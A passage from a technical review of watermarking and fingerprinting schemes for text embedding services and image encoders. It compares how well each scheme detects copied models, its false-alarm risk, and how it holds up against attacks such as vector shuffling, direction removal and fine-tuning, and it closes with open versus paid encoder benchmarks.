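Averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove the mark, because the average of several marked vectors is still *T* times a weighted average of the originals:

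$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{T e_i}{\lVert T e_i \rVert} = T\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{e_i}{\lVert T e_i \rVert}\right)$$

In Shetty and colleagues' tests, the check perfectly separated vectors marked with one secret matrix from vectors marked with another on all four datasets, with or without paraphrasing, and a single test text could be enough. This comparison did not include vectors from a service that had copied nothing.

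The matrix isn't a rotation, so it changes the similarities that search depends on. In the toy example, the similarity between cat and kitten rises from 0.96 to 0.99, but that between cat and central bank rises from 0.17 to 0.68. Shetty and colleagues tested only classification, where a trained classifier can adapt to the new space, and they acknowledge that this isn't enough to establish the quality of the embeddings.

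WET's main weakness is that the provider can reverse the matrix only if the suspect returns the entries in their original order. An attacker can shift every entry of the marked cat vector by one place without customers of the copy noticing, and reversing the matrix then gives a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.48 to the original.

The provider could counter this attack by trying all 1,536 shifts. Each row of *T* is a shifted copy of the previous row, so reversing *T* on a shifted vector gives the original embedding shifted by the same amount. A random shuffle or rotation would be much harder to undo.

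The repeating rows also make the secret easy to find. Shetty and colleagues note that an attacker who recovers one row has the whole matrix. One unmarked embedding and its marked version are normally enough to recover a row, since they give as many equations as the row has entries. A customer who embedded the same text before and after the provider switched on the watermark would have both.

### VLPMarker: one matrix for images and text

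A service like CLIP can't transform its image and text vectors separately without breaking search between them. *Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* therefore proposes VLPMarker, which applies one secret matrix, *W*, to both.

The provider collects image-caption pairs that combine two or three common objects, then shuffles the captions so that they no longer match. It trains *W* to bring these mismatched pairs closer together, while a correction after each step keeps *W* nearly orthogonal:

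$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,(WW^{T})\,W, \qquad \beta = 0.01$$

The two aims conflict because an exactly orthogonal matrix preserves every distance, so it can't bring any pair closer together. The mismatched pairs can move closer only to the extent that *W* departs from orthogonality, and every departure also distorts customers' searches.

The provider checks a suspect model in two ways. It tests whether the mismatched pairs are more similar under the suspect model than under the provider's own unmarked encoder, and it reverses *W* to compare the suspect model's embedding space with the original. If an attacker rotates all of the copied model's vectors, the second check should fail like WET's check, but the first should still work because rotation preserves the similarity between an image and a caption. An attacker could try to defeat the first check by recognising the mismatched pairs,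 much as attackers can recognise strings of trigger words.

### RegionMarker: marking texts by meaning

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionMarker*, mark a text if its embedding falls in certain secret regions. The provider uses principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to four numbers, then divides this smaller space into 16 regions with four planes. It picks about 20% of the regions, or three, and gives each one a secret vector $w_r$, which is the embedding of a chosen text. An embedding in region *r* becomes:

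$$e_p = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,e_o + \lambda\, w_r}{\lVert (1-\lambda)\,e_o + \lambda\, w_r \rVert}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

Suppose a text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the secret vector $w_r$. The dot product of the mixture with $w_r$ is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.76, and the mixture's length is √(0.64 + 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.70) = 0.95. The similarity to $w_r$ therefore rises from 0.70 to 0.76/0.95 = 0.80, while the mixture's similarity to the original embedding is still 0.99.

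A copy learns to shift the embeddings of texts with certain meanings towards certain vectors. A paraphrase usually stays in the same region, so it gets the same mark. To test a suspected copy, the provider sends it ordinary texts from inside and outside each marked region and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the two groups' similarities to $w_r$. The provider runs one test per region and keeps the smallest p-value.

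Using several secret vectors makes the watermark harder to remove. When Yang and colleagues used the same vector in every region, the CSE attack, which removes shared directions, defeated the watermark on SST2. The attack also succeeded when they skipped the reduction to four numbers. The full design survived every attack they tried, including randomly shuffling the entries and further training the copy on unmarked data. It also worked on copies ranging from 29 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

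### False alarms from ordinary geometry

Even without a watermark, texts in the same region may be closer to the secret vector than other texts, because they have similar meanings. The test can't distinguish this natural difference from a watermark. Keeping the smallest of three p-values also raises the risk of a false alarm, as running several tests does in WARDEN.

Yang and colleagues report no results for copies of an unmarked service. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented RegionMarker and found that it wrongly flagged such copies on three of four datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ on AG News and MIND.

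The difference in average similarity is a better guide than the p-value when nobody has altered the copy. The table gives this difference for texts inside and outside a marked region.

| RegionMarker: difference in cosine similarity | SST2 | Enron | AG News | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked copy (Yang and colleagues) | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.157 |
| Marked copy, entries shifted (Yang and colleagues) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
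| Marked copy, cut to 1,024 entries (Yang and colleagues) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| Unmarked copy (Chen and colleagues) | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.021 |

After the attacker shifts or cuts the vectors, the marked copies are hard to tell from unmarked ones on every dataset except SST2. Some of RegionMarker's apparent resistance to these attacks may therefore come from false alarms. Another group should repeat the comparison, because Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no official code to work from.

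Their concern has independent support, though. While developing SemMark, Li and colleagues tried putting one fixed vector in marked regions, and their test flagged unmarked copies on all four datasets. On SST2 and Enron, texts in marked regions were less similar to the secret vector than other texts were. A one-sided test, which counts only higher similarity as evidence, would have avoided those two errors.

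### GeoMark and SemMark: two ways to reduce false alarms

Chen and colleagues' own design, GeoMark, uses one secret vector *w* but applies it in several separate places. The provider picks the embedding of an ordinary text as *w*, then chooses five anchor embeddings. The first anchor is the embedding farthest from *w*. Each later one is as far as possible from the nearest of *w* and the anchors already chosen. Around each anchor, the provider draws a boundary that takes in the closest 4% of embeddings, and marks everything inside:

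$$e_p = \frac{e_o + 0.4\,w}{\lVert e_o + 0.4\,w \rVert}$$

An embedding that starts with a similarity of 0.70 to *w* ends up at 0.84, and keeps a similarity of 0.98 to its original.

Marked and unmarked texts still differ naturally in their similarity to *w* when the anchors are distant, but choosing distant anchors usually makes that difference run opposite to the watermark's effect. In copies of an unmarked service, the texts near the anchors were less similar to *w* than other texts on three datasets and about equally similar on SST2, so a one-sided test didn't flag the copies. When Chen and colleagues chose the anchors at random, the test flagged unmarked copies in some individual runs on SST2 and AG News.

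The provider asks the suspect to embed the text that produced *w*, as Peng and colleagues do to counter shuffling, so shifting or shuffling the embedding's entries has almost no effect on the test.

SemMark uses a small neural network to compute a separate mark for each text. Li and colleagues train the network so that similar texts get similar marks and every text is about equally similar to its own mark. This removes most of the natural bias, because no text starts out much closer to its mark than other texts are to theirs. The provider marks embeddings in 32 of 64 regions, and marks them more strongly in sparse areas, where changes are harder to notice.

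The marks are tied to the provider's coordinates, so if the suspect service returns vectors with fewer dimensions, the provider must fit a linear map from them to its own marked embeddings before running the test. Fitting the map could create false evidence, because it adjusts even an innocent service's vectors to resemble marked ones. Li and colleagues don't report testing this step on an innocent service.

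### A fingerprint that adds nothing to the embeddings

*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an attacker can rotate, rescale or shift all of a copy's vectors with little harm to customers. It shows that rotating every vector by 180° reverses the sign of EmbMarker's evidence. The attack works only if the provider compares the vectors with a stored secret vector, not if the provider asks the suspect to embed a secret text.

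Their alternative, POSTER, is a fingerprint, which means that it relies on properties the encoder already has. The provider embeds the same *N* inputs with its own encoder and the suspect's. It then finds the scaling *α*, rotation *R* and shift *d* that best move the suspect's vectors $p_i$ onto its own vectors $q_i$, and measures the remaining distance:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \alpha R\,p_i + d - q_i \rVert^2$$

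For copies of a text encoder, an attack combining rotation, scaling and shifting raised the average squared distance from 0.02–0.04 to about 25, and alignment brought it back down to 0.02–0.03.

The provider also needs enough inputs, because a rotation in 1,536 dimensions has about 1.2 million free parameters and can overfit a small sample. With 1,000 texts, the test did not meet its threshold of 0.001 on any of the four text datasets. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 texts in their main experiments.

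A small distance is evidence of copying only if encoders that were not copied are farther away. The provider therefore measures the distance from the suspect's aligned vectors to those of several reference encoders, and uses a t-test to check whether *s* is unusually small by comparison. Zhang and colleagues used only three references. For text, these were versions of the provider's own encoder with a small extra network on top, so the comparison gives little indication of how a competitor's independent encoder would score.

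The comparison is also biased against the suspect. In the paper's formula, the provider aligns the suspect's vectors with its own encoder and then reuses that alignment for every reference. An innocent encoder would therefore probably be closer to the provider's encoder than to the references, which it was never aligned with. The provider should fit a separate alignment for each reference.

Dar's mini-vec2vec showed that independently trained encoders can also align well under a rotation. Zhang and colleagues report no test on such an encoder, so POSTER's false-alarm rate is unknown. Their experiments show that a provider can undo a rotation, but not that a match afterward proves copying.

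### The results side by side

The next table gives each watermark's worst p-value across SST2, Enron, AG News and MIND, which is the highest for marked copies and the lowest for unmarked copies. All the marked copies were BERT models trained on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The WET and GeoMark figures come from Chen and colleagues, and the SemMark figures from Li and colleagues. The RegionMarker figures come from Yang and colleagues, except those for unmarked copies, which Chen and colleagues tested.

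| | WET | RegionMarker | SemMark | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy loss from the mark (points) | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unmarked copy | – | < 10⁻¹⁰ | > 0.17 | > 0.38 |
| Marked copy, no attack | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Paraphrasing | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻³ | – | < 0.002 |
| Entries shifted by 100 places | > 0.96 | < 0.01 | – | < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Fewer entries | test fails | < 0.02 | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 10⁻⁷ |
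| Direction removal (CSE) | < 10⁻¹⁰ | < 0.05 | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ |

GeoMark has the most complete results, since it passed every test, including the one on unmarked copies. RegionMarker passes only at the lenient threshold of 0.05. At the threshold of 0.005 that Peng and colleagues suggested for EmbMarker, RegionMarker's reported bounds don't establish that the watermark can be detected after direction removal, shifting or cutting.

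Except for WET's, all results for marked copies come from the method's own authors, and in each of the three papers only the authors' own method survives every test. No paper compares all four methods. The groups also disagree about older watermarks. When the attacker translated the SST2 texts into another language and back, Yang and colleagues could no longer detect WARDEN (p > 0.30), but Chen and colleagues could (p < 10⁻⁴). Both groups found that ESpeW survives CSE, so Li and colleagues' failure to detect it looks like the exception.

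Removing 50 directions with CSE made GeoMark's evidence look stronger, raising the difference in similarity on MIND from 0.09 to 0.36. This is probably because ada-002's embeddings share a large common component, and removing it magnifies the remaining differences. Natural differences between regions might grow in the same way, so the CSE results need to be checked against the false-alarm rate on unmarked embeddings after CSE, which none of the three papers reports.

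All the accuracy figures are for classification. A watermark that moves a fifth or half of all embeddings could also reorder search results near the edge of a marked region, where one document gets the mark and an almost identical one doesn't. If both start with a similarity of 0.70, the marked document's similarity changes by about 0.15 with RegionMarker's settings and about 0.22 with GeoMark's.

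### Attackers who know the design

These jumps could also expose the secret vector. An attacker who knows how a region-based watermark works could send pairs of nearly identical texts and look for pairs whose embeddings are unusually far apart. Each such pair would probably straddle a boundary, and the difference between its two embeddings would point roughly towards the secret vector. GeoMark uses the same vector everywhere, so the attacker could average the differences over many pairs. None of the papers tests this attack, and it would require more queries.

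*HaloMark* (Sharma, 2026) tests stronger attackers on a related problem. It marks individual vectors to trace their origin, and the marks aren't designed to survive the training of a copy. Sharma assumes that the attacker knows the watermarking method and has many pairs of clean and marked vectors. Under such an attack, detection of an approximate version of WET was no better than chance. Detection of a version of ESpeW fell nearly to chance against a network trained on 100,000 pairs to restore the clean vectors.

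The outcome also depended on the encoder. If an encoder's embeddings varied mainly along relatively few directions, a network trained on ten pairs of clean and marked vectors could remove every mark Sharma tried. An embedding service doesn't normally provide the clean versions, but customers may have some from before the watermark was introduced.

### Copies of several services and copies of another size

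None of these papers tests a copy trained on several services, though Tamber and colleagues have already built one from Cohere's and OpenAI's embeddings. If only one of the two providers had used a watermark like GeoMark, a similarity difference of 0.10 in its half of the joined vector would shrink to about 0.05 overall, because both halves have equal weight. Variation in the other half would also make the difference harder to detect. A provider using WET would first have to find its own part of the vector, and it could not do this directly if the attacker had rotated the whole vector.

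Tests on vectors of another size are limited too. Yang and colleagues cut the embeddings from 1,536 entries to 1,024, as did Chen and colleagues. This is a mild change compared with the shortening that OpenAI offers its customers. RegionMarker and GeoMark can run their tests at any length because the suspect model embeds the secret text itself, but a much shorter vector may hold too little of the watermark. POSTER's formula assumes vectors of equal length. A provider could pad the shorter ones with zeros, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

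## Proving that an image encoder was copied

Like a text provider, the owner of an image encoder must show that a suspect's network learned from its own. The text watermarks change each vector as the API returns it. For image encoders, researchers have mostly trained a watermark into the network or looked for traces that the owner's private training images leave in a copy.

### Why tests for classifiers fail

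One common ownership test for classifiers is a backdoor watermark. The owner trains the classifier to give a chosen label, such as "truck", to any image with a secret patch in one corner. If a suspect's classifier also labels patched cats and frogs as trucks, it is probably a copy. An encoder returns embeddings instead of labels, so the owner can't choose a label for patched images. Customers do train classifiers on the embeddings, but Cong, He and Zhang (2022) point out in *SSLGuard* that the owner doesn't know which tasks they will pick.

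Dataset inference needs no watermark and tests whether a model behaves as if it had been trained on the owner's private data. Training tends to leave a classifier's own training examples further from the boundaries between classes than new examples are. A copy inherits some of this pattern even if the attacker never saw the private images. But an encoder trained on unlabelled images has no class boundaries. It also overfits less, because the images are altered so heavily during training that exactly the same picture rarely appears twice.

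### A weak signal in the loss

In their paper on the difficulty of defending encoders, Dziedzic and colleagues replaced the distance to a boundary with the training loss. They used the owner's projection head to compute the loss on private training images and on public ones. A significantly lower loss on the private images would suggest that the encoder had learned from them.

The signal was too weak to use. In four tests on self-supervised encoders, the p-values ranged from 0.79 to 1.0. On networks trained with labels, the p-value was below 0.05 in five of nine tests.

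Measuring the distance between a suspect's vectors and the target's was no more reliable. When the target was a CIFAR10 encoder, the average distance to an independent encoder, trained on the same images from a different random start, was 34.1. The average distance to a copy made with 50,000 queries was 14.6 if the copy was trained with squared error, but 40.0 if it was trained with InfoNCE. By this measure, the InfoNCE copy was less like the target than the independent encoder was, probably because InfoNCE compares only the directions of vectors, so the copy's vectors can differ in length from the target's.

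### Comparing likelihoods

Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, found a stronger signal by looking at how an encoder's vectors are distributed. Their test has four steps:

1. Before training, the owner sets aside a random sample of its images, which the encoder never sees.
2. An arbitrator, such as a law-enforcement agency, splits the private training images into two parts. It passes one part through the suspect's encoder and fits a probability density to the resulting vectors.
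3. The arbitrator passes the other part and the unseen images through the same encoder, and computes how likely each vector is under that density.
4. A t-test checks whether the training images have a higher average log-likelihood than the unseen ones.

The density is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of *K* bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

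Here *h* is an embedding, and each cluster has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that describes its shape. Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 clusters for CIFAR10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet.

An independent encoder was trained on neither set of images, so the density should fit both about equally well. The target and its copies represent the training images slightly differently from the other set, and this difference is tiny for any one image but adds up over thousands. If the p-value is below 0.05, the arbitrator concludes that the suspect is a copy. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

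The table gives the p-values. The copies used InfoNCE and between 50,000 and 250,000 queries.

| Encoder tested | Target trained on CIFAR10 | Target trained on SVHN | Target trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target itself | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Copy, CIFAR10 queries | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy, SVHN queries | 0.040 | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0003 |
| Copy, STL10 queries | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
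| Copy, ImageNet queries | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
| Independent, trained on SVHN or CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The test flagged all twelve copies and none of the independent encoders. It also flagged, with p-values below 0.01, copies whose vectors the attacker had shuffled, padded with zeros or put through a linear transformation. These changes matter little because the arbitrator fits the density to whatever vectors the suspect encoder returns. For ImageNet, though, the clusters did not model correlations between vector entries, so a general rotation might change the fit.

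The gap between the weakest copy, at 0.040, and the closest independent encoder, at 0.075, is narrow. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the independent encoder could have fallen below 0.05 in one of them. The very small p-values are also unstable. For the SVHN target and 50,000 CIFAR10 queries, the paper gives 0.0002 in one table and 10⁻¹⁷ in another.

### Small attacks and fine-tuning

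The test works poorly on copies made with few queries. With 5,000 queries, it was inconclusive in all six combinations of target and query set, with p-values from 0.07 to 0.99. Many of those copies performed badly, but one copy of the SVHN encoder, made with 7,000 CIFAR10 queries, slightly beat its target on CIFAR10 and STL10. It trailed by 11 points on SVHN. The test was inconclusive for this copy too, with a p-value of 0.47. StolenEncoder, which needs only a few thousand queries, might produce good copies that this test misses.

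An attacker can also train the finished copy a little further on other images. Dziedzic and colleagues did this to a copy of the SVHN encoder, using contrastive training on CIFAR10.

| Extra epochs | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.85 |

The copy had taken 100 epochs to train, so 25 more would add relatively little training. The paper doesn't report the fine-tuned copies' accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the target's quality they kept.

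Sha and colleagues report that their attack, Cont-Steal, easily bypasses dataset inference, but they used two similarity scores from the same paper instead of running the significance test. The cosine score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors for the same image, after centring. The mutual information score estimates how much information one encoder's vectors contain about the other's, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the target scores 1.

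| Encoder | Mutual information score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cont-Steal copy | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Cont-Steal copy after fine-tuning | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Independent encoder | 0.11 | 0.00 |

After fine-tuning, the copy's scores are close to those of an independent encoder, but these scores are a poor substitute for the significance test. In Dziedzic and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the entries of a copy's vectors cut its cosine score from 0.50 to 0.002, yet the test still detected shuffled copies. The mutual information score barely separated copies of the SVHN encoder, at 0.94 to 0.96, from independent encoders, at 0.90. Dziedzic and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that a copy can evade detection, and it is not specific to Cont-Steal.

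### Why a plain backdoor disappears

Sha and colleagues also tried watermarking an encoder with BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor that makes classifiers built on the encoder misclassify images with a trigger patch. On CIFAR10, the trigger worked on 99.8% of images with the target encoder but 13.0% with a Cont-Steal copy, compared with 9.5% with a clean encoder. On STL10 and Fashion-MNIST, it worked no more often with the copies than with clean encoders. Some of the watermark may have survived on SVHN, where the trigger worked on 30.3% of images with the copy and 10.3% with a clean encoder.

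The attacker's photographs don't contain the trigger patch, so the vectors the attacker collects don't show how the target encoder responds to it. EmbMarker avoids this problem in text because its trigger words occur naturally in customers' queries. For images, either the watermark has to affect ordinary images too, or the owner has to find a trigger that works on a copy trained without it.

### Rotation as a mark in every embedding

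Dziedzic and colleagues marked every image's vector. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore alterations such as cropping. The owner secretly picks another alteration and trains the encoder to record it instead.

In the experiments, that alteration was rotation. The owner rotates each training image once by an angle between 0° and 180° and once by an angle between 180° and 360°. A small network, the predictor, learns to predict from the embedding which range the angle came from. The owner trains the encoder and predictor together, so the encoder learns to include the range in its embeddings.

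The owner tests a suspect encoder by sending it rotated images and feeding the returned vectors to the predictor. The predictor should be about 50% accurate on vectors from an independent encoder. On vectors from copies, its accuracy was between 54.5% and 63.9% when the attacker had not rotated its queries, and up to 78.5% when it had.

| Target | Queries | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
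| CIFAR10 encoder | 10,000 | 0.07 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| CIFAR10 encoder | 50,000 | 0.11 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| SVHN encoder | 10,000 | 0.06 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| SVHN encoder | 50,000 | 0.09 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

An effect of 0.07 is consistent with an accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. An effect this weak can still have a tiny p-value if there are enough test images. Random guessing would get at least 57 out of 100 right about 10% of the time, but at least 570 out of 1,000 only about five times in a million.

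Beating random guessing does not prove copying, because an independent encoder may also record something about rotation. Photographs usually have a right way up, and the owner's predictor could pick up a little of that information by luck. If it scored 52% on 10,000 images from an independent encoder, the p-value would be about 0.00003. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes independent encoders don't carry this information about rotation, but they compared the copies with only one such encoder.

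They also assume that the attacker can't guess the secret alteration. An attacker may not need to guess it, because the predictor relies on the entries of each vector being in their original order, and shuffling them would probably defeat it. The owner also has to retrain its encoder to add the mark, which is expensive if the encoder is large.

### SSLGuard: practising on a simulated thief

Cong and colleagues went back to a trigger but designed it to survive copying. The owner picks a secret vector *s* of 256 random numbers and puts a patterned trigger over 35% of each of 100 photographs. A small network, the decoder *G*, turns an embedding into 256 numbers. The watermark rate is the share of the trigger photographs, $D_v$, for which the decoder's output resembles the secret vector:

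$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{x \in D_v} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{sim}\left(G(f(x)),\, s\right) > 0.5\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the cosine similarity is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. Two random vectors of 256 numbers are nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of only 1/√256, or about 0.06, so a value above 0.5 almost never occurs by chance. The owner claims that the suspect encoder is a copy if the watermark rate is above 0.5.

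The owner trains the mark using a shadow encoder that simulates the thief's surrogate. In each round, the owner first trains the shadow encoder to match the marked encoder's vectors on ordinary photographs, as a thief would train a real surrogate. The owner then updates the trigger and the decoder so that the decoder can recover the secret vector from the shadow and marked encoders but not from the original, unmarked one. Finally, the owner updates the marked encoder so that the decoder can recover the secret vector from its output on trigger photographs, while its output on ordinary photographs stays close to the original encoder's.

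Cong and colleagues marked three public ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet. The watermark rate was 1.00 in the marked encoders and between 0.90 and 1.00 in nine copies. When they left out the shadow encoder, which simulates theft, the rate in copies fell to 0.00. Marking took 11 to 18 hours on one graphics card, far less than training the encoders from scratch, and accuracy on other tasks hardly changed.

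However, the attackers in these tests closely resembled the simulated thief. Both used STL10 photographs and a cosine loss, and two of the three attacks also used the shadow encoder's architecture. An encoder stolen using different images or a contrastive loss might not pick up the mark. The decoder also depends on the order of each vector's entries, so shuffling them is an obvious attack. Cong and colleagues tested only adding noise to the suspect's vectors and rounding them. The owner could first align the suspect's vectors with its own, as POSTER does, but would then have to check that the alignment didn't create false evidence.

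### SSL-WM: reading the mark through a classifier

A thief might use a stolen encoder in an app that shows outsiders only labels, such as the names of traffic signs, and never the embeddings. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a watermark for this case in *SSL-WM*. The owner trains the encoder to give nearly the same vector to every image that contains a trigger. Any classifier built on the encoder should then give all of these images the same label, although the owner can't predict which one.

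The owner measures how varied the labels are with Shannon entropy, which is 3.3 bits if the labels are spread evenly over ten classes and zero if every image gets the same label. The owner computes the entropy for several sets of clean images and for one set with the trigger, $H_{\mathrm{wm}}$, then calculates an outlier index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\mathrm{median}(H) - H_{\mathrm{wm}}}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

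*H* is the set of all the entropies, and MAD is their median absolute distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the entropies follow a bell curve. Lv and colleagues claim ownership when the index is above 3.

They tested 22 classifiers built on marked encoders, 19 of them for images. The index averaged 33.5 and was never below 3.67. For the 22 classifiers built on unmarked encoders, it never exceeded 1.22, but two had an index below −3. A bell curve would put only 0.3% of values more than three units from the centre in either direction. Those two were not false alarms, because only high values count as evidence of copying, but they suggest that the threshold's real false-alarm rate is unknown.

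When Lv and colleagues applied the same check to SSLGuard's mark, the mark passed on only one of four tasks. But SSL-WM covers only theft of the encoder's stored weights, and Lv and colleagues leave copying through an API to future work. The BadEncoder result suggests that SSL-WM's mark wouldn't survive such copying either, since an attacker's queries wouldn't contain the trigger. Training the mark against a simulated thief, as in SSLGuard, might help.

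### Marks for large vision models

Recent work covers large vision models that owners distribute under a licence. *ActiveMark* (2025) uses a small encoder-decoder network to embed a watermark in the model's hidden representations of chosen images, and is meant to protect models that others fine-tune for classification or segmentation. In *RandMark*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) embed random watermarks in a similar way and report that their method rarely flags unmarked models or misses functional copies of marked ones.

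A fine-tuned model starts from the owner's weights, but a surrogate that an API attacker trains may start from random ones, so a mark can survive fine-tuning and still not appear in a surrogate. Reading the hidden representations also requires more access than an embedding service gives its customers.

*StegGuard* (2023) is closer to the API setting because it proposes a fingerprint for encoders that companies sell as cloud services. It covers encoders trained by contrastive learning and those trained to fill in hidden parts of images, such as MAE.

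### What a small p-value proves

In dataset inference, a small p-value is evidence that the suspect encoder learned from the owner's training images, but not that it was copied from the owner's encoder. If two companies collected the same photographs from the internet and each trained an encoder honestly, either company's test could flag the other's encoder as a copy.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test any independent encoders trained on the same dataset as the target. Their largest target was trained on ImageNet, a public dataset that stood in for private data. The test would probably flag another developer's ImageNet encoder as a copy even if it was trained independently. An owner could restrict the test to images that nobody else has, but Sha and colleagues object that large encoders are usually trained on public data.

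The test can also lead to a false accusation if the unseen images differ systematically from the training images. If the owner trained on photographs from one year and held out photographs from the next, any encoder might represent the two groups differently. Dziedzic and colleagues had to merge and resplit SVHN because its standard training and test images come from different distributions. An owner that didn't hold out a random sample before training can't run the test properly afterwards.

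Testing many suspects raises the risk of a false alarm, as running several tests on one suspect does in WARDEN. With 20 innocent services, independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, lowers that chance to about 5%, but only eight of the twelve copies in Dziedzic and colleagues' main experiment would then be detected.

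A suspect with a p-value of 0.05 can have much more than a 5% chance of being innocent. Suppose that one of 100 services is a copy and the test always detects it. At a threshold of 0.05, the owner should also expect about five false alarms, so a flagged service has only about a one-in-six chance of being the copy. The owner needs other evidence, such as billing records that show the suspect bought millions of embeddings.

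A dishonest accuser could also manufacture evidence. Lv and colleagues forged an earlier encoder watermark, which makes classifiers mislabel any image with a trigger. Without knowing the real trigger, they computed a patch that fooled the classifiers 92% of the time. Anyone with the encoder could use such a patch to claim ownership.

SSLGuard may have a similar weakness. Its decoder has more than a million weights when it reads embeddings of 2,048 numbers, and it only has to give the right answer on 100 photographs. An accuser could therefore train a new decoder to find a "secret" vector in an innocent company's embeddings. Cong and colleagues showed that the key for one marked encoder doesn't work on another, but they didn't rule out that an accuser could make a new key to fit a particular encoder. Depositing the key with a third party before the suspect's service launches would prevent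 this.

Cosine similarity between two encoders can't alone show which one was copied, because the score is the same in both directions. Dataset inference can help, since each owner can test whether the other's encoder fits its private images better than other images.

### What access each test needs

| Test | Access to the suspect | What the owner must do first | Result on copies made from embeddings |
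|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | embeddings of many private images | hold out a random sample before training | detected with enough queries, until fine-tuning |
| BadEncoder | labels from a classifier | plant a backdoor | mostly lost |
| Rotation mark | embeddings of rotated images | retrain the encoder | detected, but the effect is small |
| SSLGuard | embeddings of 100 images | fine-tune the encoder | detected when the thief resembles the simulated one |
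| SSL-WM | labels from a classifier | train or fine-tune the encoder | not tested |

Dziedzic and colleagues assume that the arbitrator has full access to both encoders and to the private training data. The calculation needs only embeddings, so an owner could in principle do it using the suspect's public API. The ImageNet calculation used 200,000 training images, which would cost $24 to embed at Google's price. But the owner would have to send its private training images to the company it suspects of theft.

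An arbitrator avoids that problem, but a company accused of copying is unlikely to open its systems voluntarily. The owner would probably need a court order, and a watermark test through the suspect's public service could provide initial evidence for the request.

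## Whether copying still pays when open encoders are available

A provider needs these defences and tests only if someone has a reason to copy its encoder. That reason was already weak when Liu and colleagues copied Clarifai's paid service in 2022. In their tests, Google's free ImageNet encoder beat Clarifai's on all four tasks, including by 14 points on traffic signs. Free encoders have improved a great deal since then.

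### Open and paid encoders in late 2026

Text encoders are usually compared on MTEB, which has an English leaderboard of 41 tasks and a separate multilingual one. Most scores below come from Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, which recorded them on 14 October 2026. Others come from the model card for Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* and from *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), Google's report on its newest open encoder.

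| Encoder | Access | Parameters (billions) | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harrier-oss-v1-27b (Microsoft) | open, MIT licence | 27 | – | 74.3 |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b (Microsoft) | open, MIT licence | 0.6 | – | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | open, Apache 2.0 licence | 7.6 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (Alibaba) | open, Apache 2.0 licence | 0.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (Google) | open | 0.27 for text | 68.5 | 61.4 |
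| gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | paid | undisclosed | 73.3 | 68.4 |

Alibaba's larger encoder beats Google's paid one on both leaderboards, and its licence allows commercial use, as does Microsoft's.

OpenAI's and Voyage AI's encoders have incomplete results on the current English leaderboard, so they have no comparable score. On an older version with 56 tasks, OpenAI reported 64.6 for text-embedding-3-large, which it still calls its most capable embedding model. By August 2024, NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 had scored 72.3 on that version. Anyone can download NV-Embed-v2, though its licence forbids commercial use. It ranks only 24th on the current leaderboard, so OpenAI's best encoder is probably well behind the best open ones.

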